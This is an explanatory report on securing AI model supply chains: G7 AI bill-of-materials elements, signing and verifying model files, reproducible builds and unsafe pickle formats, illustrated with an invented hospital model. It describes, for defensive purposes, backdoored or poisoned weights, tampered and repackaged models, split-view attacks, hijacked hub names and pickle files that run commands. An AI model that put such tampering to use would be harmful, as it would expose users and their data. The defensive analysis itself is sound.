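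The model's hash and the hash algorithm are recorded as separate elements, so a recipient can repeat the calculation. However, the G7 group allows the hash to cover "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". A large model usually comes as several files, so two honest authors could record different hashes for the same model.

Lineage, the record of which earlier models a model derives from, has no element of its own. It goes into the model description with capabilities and known weaknesses, and the earlier model's hash has no set place. An author can still record the hash by listing the earlier model as a separate component. Unlike the general definition of a dependency, the G7 definition includes a component "largely derived from" another, so the author can also link the two entries in machine-readable form.

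The element for training properties should describe the techniques used at every stage, from pretraining to fine-tuning. A link to existing documentation is enough. This saves work, but the author's signature then covers only the link, so the supplier can change the linked page without invalidating the signature.

The dataset provenance element covers the data's sources, how the data were collected, cleaned and labelled, and, for synthetic data, how they were created. Most of the statements suggested at the end of the previous section would fit here. Another element records the dataset's hash, but none records the hash algorithm, so a recipient has to guess it from the length of the hash, even though several algorithms produce hashes of the same length.

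### An entry for the hospital's model

Suppose a second hospital asks the first, St Anne's, for a copy of the fine-tuned model, and St Anne's writes an inventory to go with it. The names and values below are invented, and a full inventory would be much longer.

| Element | Entry | What the second hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author and signature | St Anne's Hospital, with its signature | Yes, with St Anne's public key |
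| Model hash value and algorithm | 9c41…e07b, SHA-256 | Yes, by hashing the file it received |
| Model description: lineage | Fine-tuned from OpenScribe-7B, release 3 | Partly, by comparing the two sets of weights |
| Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning, three passes over the data | No, author's word |
| Dataset content | 4,000 discharge letters, 2019 to 2024 | No, author's word |
| Dataset hash | 51d8…a3f6 | Not without the letters |
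| Dataset provenance | Exported from patient records; a clerk removed names | No, author's word |
| Provenance of the original training data | Unknown | Nothing to check |
| Model license | Apache 2.0 | Partly, by reading the licence of the original |

The second hospital can fully check only who wrote the inventory and whether the file it received is the one listed. It can partly test the claim that the model derives from OpenScribe, because light fine-tuning usually leaves the weights close to the original's. If the weights are far from OpenScribe's, the claim is probably false. Everything else the inventory says about what went into the model rests on St Anne's word, and some information is missing because the original developer never published it.

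The dataset hash is useful even though St Anne's can't share the confidential letters, because it commits St Anne's to one version of the dataset. If the model later harms a patient, an investigator with access to the letters can compute the hash and check whether St Anne's has handed over the dataset it listed. A match would not prove that St Anne's trained the model on that dataset.

### What follows when the hash is unknown

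The G7 group tells an author who has no access to the model file to record its hash as unknown. St Anne's would have to do this for its dictation service, which runs on another company's computers, so the entry would identify the model only by its name, identifier and version. If the company replaced the model without changing these, the inventory would stay the same, and nobody at St Anne's would know that the hospital's earlier tests no longer applied.

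The dictation company has the file, so it could not truthfully mark the hash "unknown" in its own inventory, but it might refuse to give it. Under the July rules it would then have to mark the value as withheld. The G7 elements don't repeat this distinction, so a buyer who wants it should ask for an inventory that meets both texts. A hash is useful even if the buyer never receives the file. If the company issues a new inventory with every release, the hospital will know to test again when the hash changes. However, CISA and its partners warn that hosted software may change so often that the stream of new SBOMs would overwhelm both supplier and buyer.

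An author who has downloaded a model has no reason to list its hash as "unknown", because they can compute it from the file. But the computed hash only identifies the file that arrived. Unless the author compares it with the value the developer published, the inventory could list the hash of a file that someone has tampered with.

### CycloneDX, SPDX and the Indian guidelines

The G7 agencies did not specify a file format for their elements. In practice, most people choose between SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and both have become formal standards (*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, 2025). CISA and its partners recommend accepting either. In July they dropped a third format, SWID tags, because it was not widely used.

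Both formats have added fields for AI. *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), says they can record models, datasets, provenance, lineage and licences. Most elements in St Anne's entry would therefore have a place in either format. Other G7 elements fit less well. The memo describes "security controls" and "model input-output properties" as open-ended. Under security controls, for example, one supplier might enter only "encryption" and another might attach a forty-page document. The memo says some elements may need considerable standardisation work before different organisations can fill them in consistently.

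*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared the formats with its own list of security evidence for language models. SPDX 3.0 matched well on identifiers, licences and benchmark summaries, while CycloneDX 1.6 covered little beyond basic identity. Neither had proper fields for these kinds of evidence:

- how the model file is packaged and whether loading it is safe
- changes to the model's structure, such as compressing the weights or attaching an adapter (a small set of extra weights)
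- the results of tests on the running model.

This comparison dates from October 2025 and used a different list from the G7's, so it is only a rough guide to how well the formats cover the G7's fifty elements. The G7 list also has the first gap, because it has no element for the model's file format. A supplier could therefore fill in all fifty without telling the buyer whether opening the file might run hidden code.

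India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has published its own *Technical Guidelines on Bill of Materials*, which CISA and its partners cite. Version 2.0 outlines requirements for AI, software, hardware and cryptography in one document. India is not in the G7 and did not sign the G7's AI list, but CERT-In co-authored the general minimum for software of July 2026. A supplier who sells in both India and the G7 countries therefore has one shared base for software and two separate texts on AI.

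### What real inventories contain

Many open-weight models reach their users through Hugging Face, a public website where developers upload models with a documentation page called a model card. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated inventories for 97,940 of these models, all with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool that reads a model's public information, writes a CycloneDX file and scores the file's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3.

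Much of that score comes from basic information that every inventory had, so it does not show that the inventories were about half complete. Each one received full marks for required fields such as the format's name and version. The lowest marks in the five categories add up to 49.1 points, and a 5% penalty for missing fields reduces the total to 46.6, the lowest score of any model. An inventory with almost no real documentation therefore scores nearly 47, less than eight points below the average.

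A licence appeared in 73% of the inventories, datasets in 39%, technical limitations in 17% and a link to a research paper in 13.5%. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 inventories had one that was more than placeholder text. A buyer's software would have accepted almost all of them if it checked only whether the description field was filled in.

Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. Erfan and colleagues found no statement of intended use in any inventory, yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) identified intended use as a recurring topic in its sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards. At least some of the nearly 98,000 repositories probably described intended use, but the tool couldn't find the information or put it in the right field.

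A high score also doesn't mean that a model came directly from its developer. The 269 inventories with the top score of 68.7 were mostly for redistributed or compressed versions of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn about repackaged copies like these.

Studies using other methods also found large gaps in documentation. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined 500 Hugging Face models and found that nearly 68% had no information about training data and about 85% had none about the training process. An earlier analysis of 159,000 models, summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that only 14% disclosed training datasets and 32% disclosed licences. Erfan and colleagues excluded rarely downloaded models, so their higher figures don't show that documentation has improved.

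In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) assessed the accuracy and completeness of evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, from licences and consent to wages and energy use, for 26 models that can write code. A language model scored the evidence out of 5, and the researchers compared a sample of its judgements with human annotators'. The model cards alone averaged 1.77. Adding the papers and other documents that the publishers had referred to raised the average to 2.82.

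An inventory can miss public information. In one example, the OWASP tool found the technical paper for OLMo 2 7B, an open model, but reported the model's energy consumption as missing, even though the paper gives 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining.

Following references creates a different problem, because publishers often use one document for several models or releases. Xu and colleagues found cases where evidence was attached to the wrong model or version. If St Anne's inventory linked to a description of OpenScribe's release 2, it might list training data that release 3 never used. That would be worse for the hospital than a blank field, because the entry would look complete.

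Many of these problems arise because the inventory is assembled after training, from whatever the developer published. *AIBoMGen* (Erfan and colleagues, 2026) proposes producing the inventory during training, using a system that records the datasets, software environment and hashes, then signs the result. This would help St Anne's document its own fine-tuning, but not the training done before the hospital downloaded the model.

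### Objections and replies

Reactions to the G7 list were positive, with reservations. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Dmitry Raidman, co-founder of the software company Cybeats, said the list covers 80 to 90% of what is needed. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs for years before co-writing the institute's memo, called it a good document but objected to its name. He said "These aren't the minimum elements" because none of them is mandatory.

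Daniel Bardenstein, who runs Manifest Cyber and has built an AIBOM generator, told CyberScoop he was concerned about how easily organisations could put the list into practice. Someone has to fill in the fields that software can't, and do it again for every release. If customers ask for different lists, a vendor has to rearrange the same information for each of them. Friedman and Leiserson think the list should be narrowed to information that suppliers can obtain, preferably automatically, and that helps customers respond to threats. Their draft legislation names 21 fields for officials to consider. They regard several of these as hard to standardise, including the data's country of origin, which is unclear for a dataset assembled from all over the world.

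**Trade secrets.** Many of the largest commercial developers keep their training data and lineage secret. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that provenance information will therefore often be missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the provenance fields anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps, hoping that this visibility and pressure from customers will lead developers to disclose more. They also suggest that a buyer with a specific concern could ask for assurance on that point alone. For example, a European company could ask for a certificate that the data met its privacy requirements, without seeing the full list of sources. This seems realistic for large buyers, but a single hospital has little leverage over a major developer.

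A complete-looking form can make weak information look reliable. The G7 list includes an element for a dataset's statistical properties, such as the mean and variance. These make sense for a table of blood pressures but reveal little about billions of web pages, and the G7 group says to include them "when relevant". For the remaining fields, a practical remedy would be to label each value as checked, supplied by somebody else or unknown, much as the table for St Anne's does, but the G7 list doesn't include such labels.

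The search for the faulty unpacking library worked because the researcher's report and the hospital's SBOM used the same identifier. No widely used public database provides such identifiers for poisoned or backdoored weights. The G7 element for vulnerabilities can hold a fixed link to the supplier's own security page, so the customer may depend on the supplier to report faults in its own product. Recording a model's lineage partly solves this problem. If researchers announced a backdoor in OpenScribe-7B release 3, both hospitals could search their inventories for that name and find the letter model. They could not find it by searching for the release's hash, because fine-tuning had changed the hash. They would still have to test whether the backdoor had survived the fine-tuning.

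Friedman and Leiserson don't expect better lists or stronger demand to solve these problems alone. A list that no buyer asks for could have little practical use, but if buyers require lists before there is an agreed one, every vendor would have to fill in several incompatible forms. Their draft legislation gives officials 540 days to agree on the minimum elements for government purchases and another 180 to start writing them into contracts, about two years in all.

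In the meantime, they propose that contracts require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and assess new risks against it. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of third-party software components without prescribing its exact form. St Anne's could put such a clause in its dictation contract now. The weakness, acknowledged in the memo, is that the customer doesn't see the inventory and has to trust that it exists, with contract law as the remedy if it doesn't.

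The G7 group writes that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient "by itself" to improve security. It wants organisations to connect the inventory to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. This works for the software in an AI system, where such tools exist, but much less well for weights and datasets. An inventory also can't record everything a running system does. An AI agent may call outside tools or start other agents for a few minutes, and Raidman's main complaint was that the G7 list doesn't adequately cover this runtime activity.

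The group also considered an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system makes decisions by itself, and recognised that it could help people judge the damage from a compromise. It decided against a separate element, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules. St Anne's could have one model that drafts letters for a doctor to read and another that sends them itself, both with the same weights, hash and training data. The data-flow element might show this difference if its author described it carefully, but staff responding to a backdoor report would have no single field they could use to decide which system to switch off first.

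## Signing and verifying model files

Listing a model's hash in an inventory is useful only if someone compares it with the actual file. Government guidance tells organisations to do this, but mostly doesn't specify which files to hash, where to find the correct value or whose signature to accept. An industry group has since written a procedure that specifies which files to hash and helps with the other two questions.

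### What the guidance asks for

The eight agencies cover the subject very briefly. In NCSC-NZ's edition, they tell organisations to check a model's integrity with methods such as checksums, hashes and digital signatures. A simple checksum catches accidental damage, such as an interrupted download, but an attacker can easily alter the file without changing the checksum, which is not true of a hash. An organisation could therefore follow the agencies' wording by using only simple checksums and have almost no protection against an attacker.

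NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) has more detail on what to do once a model has arrived. Organisations should confirm the origin and integrity of each artefact, hash every release of the model and keep an encrypted copy in a tamper-proof archive. They should store the hashes or encryption keys in a separate vault or a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. An intruder who altered the hospital's model would then have to break into a second place to hide the change. This also works for the fine-tuned model, which no outside developer has signed. The agencies' example of encrypting weight files to protect their integrity is less convincing, because encryption hides a file's contents but only some kinds also detect changes to it.

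ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets the clearest duty for developers. Under provision 5.2.4-1.2, they "shall release cryptographic hashes" for model components that they make available to others. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a developer who releases no hashes does not conform to the standard. The stated purpose is to let others verify that the components are authentic. A hash alone can't do this, but the standard does not require a signature. ETSI also counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so if St Anne's followed the standard and shared its letter model with the second hospital, it would have to release hashes too.

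NIST's Special Publication 800-218A (2024), a set of secure development practices for generative AI, lets developers choose between hashes and signatures. It also recommends that organisations verify acquired models before using them. Like the other documents, it does not specify a procedure.

### A signed list of files

A large model usually consists of several weight files, a settings file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. If the developer signed each file separately, users would have to collect and check many signatures, and these would not show that the files belonged together.

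In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format for signing all of a model's files at once. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The developer runs a program that hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. The program then signs the manifest and saves it with the signature in a small separate file. Because the program doesn't change the model files, the method works with any file format.

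A user who downloads the model first checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the expected signer. The user's program then hashes the downloaded files and compares each result with the manifest. The model passes only if every component matches, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group. CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF format.

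CoSAI also suggests computing a root hash from the whole list, so that other documents can refer to the model by a single value. This would help with the G7 inventories, in which two honest authors could record different hashes for a model with several files. Both authors would still have to use the same method, because the tool can hash large files whole or in pieces, and the two methods produce different lists.

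### Changing the hospital's model

Suppose OpenScribe-7B arrives as four files, and its developer signs releases as releases@openscribe.example. The values in this manifest are invented.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest |
|---|---|
| weights-1 | a17c…40de |
| weights-2 | 5be0…91f3 |
| settings | 03f9…c82a |
| tokenizer | d482…7b16 |

The next table shows what happens when the hospital checks the files against this developer's identity after various changes.

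| Change | Signature check | Hash check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Valid | All match | Pass |
| One byte of weights-2 altered | Valid | weights-2 differs | Fail |
| weights-1 and weights-2 swap names | Valid | Both differ | Fail |
| Tokenizer replaced with the one from release 2 | Valid | Tokenizer differs | Fail |
| One byte altered and the manifest edited to match | Invalid | Not reached | Fail |
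| One byte altered and a new manifest signed by the attacker | Wrong signer | Not reached | Fail |
| Weights quantised | Valid | Both weight files differ | Fail |
| All weights fine-tuned | Valid | Both weight files differ | Fail |

The swapped files fail because the manifest ties each hash to a file name. A program that only checked whether all four hashes were present would accept the swap. The tokenizer from release 2 is a genuine file that the developer may have signed, so separate signatures would not necessarily reveal the mixture. The manifest reveals it because it describes one particular release.

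If the attacker signs a new manifest, verification will catch the change only if the hospital specifies whose signature it expects, because the new signature is mathematically valid and the hashes match the altered files. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package that implements the OpenSSF format, has a default method for signing but requires the user to configure verification because "there are no sensible defaults".

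Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. This routine change alters the weight files, as does fine-tuning, so verification shows a mismatch, just as it does after tampering. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and put the changes in a separate adapter file. The original files then still match, but the adapter is not on the developer's list, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the model that the hospital runs.

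Whoever changes the model therefore has to sign the result, and CoSAI wants this for every derived model, whether made by fine-tuning, quantisation or another technique. A developer can also quantise its own model and sign the smaller version, so that users don't have to trust a copy quantised by someone else. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is an individual's proposal and not a standard, covers signatures for both the original and the quantised version.

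### Keys, accounts and the public log

The traditional way to sign is with a long-lived private key. St Anne's could create a key pair, keep the private key in a hardware security module and give the second hospital the public key directly. This is simple between two organisations that know each other. But anyone who steals the private key can sign as St Anne's, and the second hospital may have no way to tell the thief's signatures from St Anne's own.

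The OpenSSF format also supports Sigstore, a free signing service that uses online accounts to identify signers. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works during training. The developer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that account. The certificate expires after a short time, long enough to sign one model, so the developer has no permanent key to protect.

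Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public, append-only log. The developer distributes the model with proof that the log contains the entry, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that verification checks both the certificate and the log entry.

The log also lets developers notice when someone else signs in their name. If an intruder took over the OpenScribe account and signed a backdoored model, users would accept the signature, but the signing would appear in the log. Sigstore therefore advises signers to watch for entries under their identity. The log doesn't stop anyone from signing, so this safeguard helps only developers who watch it.

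Google (2025) makes the stronger claim that the system rules out split-view attacks, so every user gets exactly the same model. The log alone can't guarantee this. A dishonest developer could sign two different models as release 3 and send one only to St Anne's. Both would have genuine signatures and log entries, so both would pass. The second signing would leave public evidence, but somebody would have to find it and notice that both entries were for release 3.

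An automated training system can also sign files under its own identity, without a person logging in. The certificate then names a workflow, such as a script on GitHub, instead of an employee's email address. This shows more about how the file was produced, and it still works after the employee leaves. It also keeps staff email addresses out of a permanent public log, where a hospital might not want them. An organisation that wants to keep its signing private can run its own copy of Sigstore or use ordinary keys.

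### Names that change hands

Many programs fetch a model by its publisher's name and its own. If the publisher deletes its account and the hub lets someone else register the same name, the new owner can upload a different model under the old names, and programs that still request them may download it. Split-view poisoning exploits the same weakness in web addresses.

Checking a signature prevents this if the user knows the original signer's identity and accepts only that signer. The new owner of the hub account can sign the replacement model, but not with the original publisher's key or email account. Accepting any valid signature gives no such protection, and neither does looking up the expected signer on the hub's model page, because the new owner controls that page too.

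The user should therefore get the identity from somewhere else, ideally the developer's own website. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, gives the email address that users should require when they check its Granite models. St Anne's could record OpenScribe's address in its model registry next to the approved version and its root hash. If a later release had a different signer, staff would have to find out why before approving it.

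Email addresses can change hands as well. If OpenScribe's developer went out of business and its domain expired, whoever bought the domain could receive mail at the old address and perhaps use it to open an account with an identity provider. The buyer could then sign a release 4 under the familiar name. The recorded hash would still protect release 3, but no technical check can show that the people behind an address are still the people the hospital decided to trust.

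### Valid signatures on old or harmful models

CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model, but this is true only for users who check the signature themselves and refuse unsigned models. Sigstore proposes that hubs could check signatures and show the result on the model's page for users to rely on. However, a compromised hub could show a passing result for an altered file.

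A dishonest hub could also send out an old release. If OpenScribe's developer had fixed a serious fault in release 3, the hub could keep serving release 2 to the hospital. Release 2 would pass every check, because the developer signed it. A model registry helps because it lists the exact version the hospital approved, but someone has to notice that a newer release exists.

In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders broke into the system that assembled the company's software and inserted malicious code. SolarWinds then signed the product with its own genuine certificate, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of how signing keys can leak, but the software was compromised before it was signed, and a short-lived certificate would not have helped.

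The same could happen to a model if an intruder altered its weights between the end of training and publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. If the two lists of hashes differ, the developer can tell that someone changed the files in between. Signing twice still doesn't detect poisoned training data, and a signed file can contain code that runs when the user opens it. CoSAI therefore suggests that a user's policy might reject risky file formats even when the signature is valid.

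CoSAI also claims that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when a model fails, which seems wrong. A signature helps a developer show that someone tampered with the model after release, but it is evidence against the developer if the model was already harmful when they signed it.

### Recording how a model was built

A signer can also make signed statements about how a model came to exist. These statements are called attestations. CoSAI describes three kinds:

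- integrity claims, which give the model's hash
- provenance claims, which say what process and inputs produced it
- property claims, such as a score on a particular test

Two existing projects supply most of what is needed for provenance claims. in-toto defines a common format for attestations. Each attestation identifies its files by their hashes and adds a block of information whose layout depends on the kind of claim. The OpenSSF manifest uses this format. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines that organisations can adopt in stages. Its provenance format records which system built a file, from what inputs and with what instructions.

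SLSA's build levels mainly concern how much a reader can trust the record of how software was built. At the first level, a record exists, but anyone involved might have written it. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At the third, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the people whose instructions it runs. For a model, the third level would prevent an engineer from leaving poisoned training documents out of the record, provided the training service recorded all its inputs correctly.

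St Anne's could use these tools to connect its letter model to OpenScribe. The hospital would first verify the original and save its root hash. After fine-tuning, it would sign a new manifest and a provenance statement containing the following information:

| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Root hash of the letter model |
| Base model | Root hash of OpenScribe-7B, release 3 |
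| Training data | Hash of the 4,000 letters |
| Process | Version of the fine-tuning script and its settings |
| Signer | St Anne's training system |

The second hospital can check St Anne's signature on the letter model, follow the base model's hash to OpenScribe's manifest, and check OpenScribe's signature too. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and places it at the second of three maturity levels.

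As with a signed inventory, the signatures don't show that the claims are true. CoSAI responds that users who discover a false claim can stop trusting the signer. This gives large developers a reason to be honest, because they have a reputation to protect and many people examining their work. It offers weak protection against unknown signers or false claims that nobody can check.

The software for this is still incomplete. Version 1.1.1 of the signing package lists files and hashes in the signed statement, but its developers have left adding model-card information for later. Their separate project for SLSA model provenance works with GitHub's automation service and Google's cloud. A hospital that trains on its own machines would have to assemble the provenance statement itself. CoSAI warns that users will often find incomplete chains because earlier developers provided only a basic signature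 or none.

### Rebuilding a model to check it

The eight agencies also recommend reproducible builds, in which developers release a model's components with instructions so that users can build the final model themselves and verify it with a checksum. The agencies say this makes the components easier to examine and reduces the risk of poisoning or hidden malware.

The idea comes from ordinary software, where anyone with the same source code and tools should get the same program, byte for byte. If several people rebuild a program and their hashes match the published one, they can be fairly confident that nobody inserted anything during the official build. The agencies describe developers releasing the components "rather than" the complete model, but for this check users also need a hash of the developer's finished model, or at least of somebody else's build, to compare with their own.

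Large trained models are much harder to rebuild. Most developers don't release their training data, and few users could afford to repeat the training even if they had the data. Each full rebuild of even a fairly small model with published data, such as OLMo 2 7B, would need roughly as much electricity as the original training.

Even someone with the data and electricity to retrain the model would probably get a different file. Computers round numbers during training, so the order of additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store the difference. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units, and the order can vary between runs or between types of chip. Each difference is tiny, but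 every training step builds on the previous one, so the final weights differ. A single different bit changes the hash, even if the two models behave almost identically.

Developers can force a fixed order of operations, which is usually slower but can work for a small fine-tuning run on one machine. They can also often repeat a quantisation exactly. If the second hospital received a quantised copy of OpenScribe from a stranger, it could download the signed original, run the same version of the quantisation program with the same settings and compare hashes. A match would show that the stranger had added nothing. The agencies' advice is therefore much more practical for conversions like this than for training.

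Researchers have also looked for ways to verify training without repeating all of it. In one approach, proof of learning, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and records the data used between saves. A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. Repeating 10 intervals out of 1,000 takes about 1% of the computation used for the original training. But if an attacker altered only one interval, a verifier who picked 10 at random would have only a 1% chance of checking it.

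The verifier also has to allow for rounding differences, and other researchers have exploited this tolerance to construct false records that pass. Cryptographic proofs could instead show, without revealing the data, that a developer followed the stated training process. Producing them takes so much computation that they have mostly been limited to small models.

If these methods became practical, they would show that the hospital trained its model on the letters whose hash it listed, which St Anne's inventory does not show on its own.

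### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a private key from the matching public key for the signature methods in common use today. Whoever controlled the computer could then sign anything in the key holder's name. Nobody is known to have built such a computer, but replacing signature systems takes years. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners therefore recommend quantum-resistant signatures for training data, and they cite two NIST standards from 2024. The eight-nation guidance does not recommend them for models.

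| Method | Standard | Resists quantum computers | Size of one signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with a 256-bit key | FIPS 186-5 | No | About 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA | FIPS 204 | Yes | 2,420 to 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA | FIPS 205 | Yes | 7,856 to 49,856 bytes |

ML-DSA relies on problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which mathematicians have studied for longer, but its signatures are larger. NIST approved two other hash-based methods, LMS and XMSS, in 2020. They are harder to operate safely because the signer must keep track of one-time keys and never use one twice.

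The larger signatures add almost nothing to the size of a model. The OpenSSF format needs one signature for the whole manifest, and even the largest SLH-DSA signature is under 50 kilobytes, while the weights take up many gigabytes. Size would matter to a dataset curator who signed every item separately, since 3.3 million of the largest signatures would take up about 165 gigabytes.

Software support is a bigger obstacle. The documentation for version 1.1.1 of the signing package, released in October 2025, describes elliptic-curve keys, the kind that ECDSA uses, but no quantum-resistant option. A model developer who wanted to extend the agencies' advice to weights would therefore need another tool, and so would its customers. This matters more for keys that equipment will have to trust for decades, and is not urgent for a hospital that verifies a model today and replaces it in two years.

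### Who signs models and how long it takes

NVIDIA was the first large adopter. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 with an OpenSSF signature. It signs each version of a model separately. IBM has also released signed Granite models, partly to get feedback from users. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting the format.

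These are a small part of the models people can download. Hugging Face alone hosts tens of thousands, and CoSAI gives no figure for the share of public models that are signed. Most accounts of how well signing works come from companies that helped develop the format. One Google engineer chairs the OpenSSF signing project, co-wrote its introduction and was an editor of the CoSAI paper recommending it. Anyone can test the cryptography, but the claims about easy adoption need independent confirmation. Google called version 1.0 of the package stable in April 2025, but version 1.1.1 was still listed as alpha software six months later.

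Verification takes fairly little computing time. An early version of Sigstore's documentation for the project includes timings for Falcon-7B, a 14-gigabyte model. The developers compared machines with 48 and two virtual processors, and tested both hashing files in parallel pieces and a slower method.

| Machine | Method | Time to sign | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 processors | Parallel pieces | 2.1 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
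| 48 processors | Slower method | 12.2 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| 2 processors | Either | About 2 minutes | About 2 minutes |

The developers ran each test only once. In the fastest test, the computer read nearly 8 gigabytes per second, faster than many disks allow, so the files were probably already in its memory. At the same speeds, a one-terabyte model would take about two minutes to verify on the larger machine and nearly two and a half hours on the smaller one.

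The time spent on verification also depends on how often an organisation checks. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory, because someone could alter the file in between. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of computers. For the hospital's model, a check before each start would add about two minutes on a small machine. If the letter service crashed during a busy shift, staff would be tempted to skip the check, so the hospital should make it automatic and decide beforehand who may override a failure.

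## Safe file formats, scanning and quarantine

A valid signature identifies whoever released a model, but the file may still contain code that runs as soon as someone opens it. Serialisation means saving a model to a file, and the eight-nation guidance uses the term "model serialisation attack" for adding malicious code to the saved package. The agencies mainly advise using file formats that can't carry such code and isolating downloads until staff have checked them.

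### What happens when someone opens a pickle file

Most people write machine-learning software in Python, whose built-in method for saving objects is called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. For a model, the loading program might do the following:

1. Fetch the function that turns stored bytes into a table of weights.
2. Read the location of the bytes and the dimensions of the table.
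3. Call the function with those inputs and keep the result.
4. Repeat this for the other tables, then hand over the finished model.

The loader follows the file's instructions without checking what the function does. An attacker can therefore write a file that calls the function for running operating system commands and passes it a command. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) compares a harmless pickle file with a malicious one that deletes every file on the computer. At the hospital, a command run this way could read any patient records that the person loading the model can read.

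Pickle became popular because it can save almost any Python object. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, wraps pickle inside its own files, so many users don't know they are opening pickle data. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained pickle files in March 2025.

Pickle is much less common in newer model repositories. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier figure includes old repositories that people still download, so the difference between the two doesn't measure a fall over one year.

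### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights with their names and dimensions, but no instructions to call functions. The loader copies the numbers into memory. If an attacker writes a command into the file, the loader treats it as data.

PyTorch offers a compromise called weights-only loading, which has been its default since version 2.6. The file is still a pickle, but the loader calls only functions on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues tried it on 84 malicious models, and it stopped all of them.

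Weights alone are not enough to run a model, because the user also needs code that describes how the layers fit together and prepares the input. Standard libraries already include this code for common designs, but the developer of an unusual one may supply a Python script, which can do anything a malicious pickle can. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that sharing only weights moves the problem of trust to this code.

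Some formats try to avoid this by describing the whole model as data, which a trusted library then turns into a working model. Their safety depends on the library having no flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loading systems promoted as secure, each of which let an attacker run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular library for building models. The paper's survey of practitioners found that names like "safe mode" led people to trust the settings more than they should.

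The agencies also recommend "immutable graph formats", which store a model as a fixed set of calculations. This advice is too loose, because TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph but permits some operations that can read files or contact other computers. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, warn that scanners on model hubs miss some abuses of these legitimate functions. ONNX, another graph format, is the safer choice because it allows only a limited set of predefined operations, although Kellas and colleagues note that some of these could also be abused in particular settings.

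### Do safe formats have downsides?

The agencies write that secure formats and loading settings "rarely have significant downsides". This is fair for large language models like the hospital's. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all released their models in the safetensors format, which standard software can load.

Weights-only loading is less accurate for other kinds of model. It blocked 95 of the 252 harmless models (37.7%) that Kellas and colleagues tested. The setting blocked every model from four of the 16 software libraries in the test and none from the other twelve. Those four libraries handle text labelling, audio and object recognition. St Anne's could easily run into this problem if it replaced its hosted dictation service with its own speech software.

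In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model that weights-only loading would reject. People downloaded from those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Users can add functions to the approved list, but they have to decide for themselves which are safe. The developers of flair, one of the four libraries, instead turned the protection off in their own loading function, so their users lose it without choosing to.

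Converting a model to safetensors is another option, but it requires opening the original pickle, preferably on an isolated machine. Conversion can also fail for models with unusual components. Publishers often leave the old pickle beside the new file for compatibility. Some people who fine-tune Llama 4 or Qwen 3 add a pickle file of their training settings to a model that had none.

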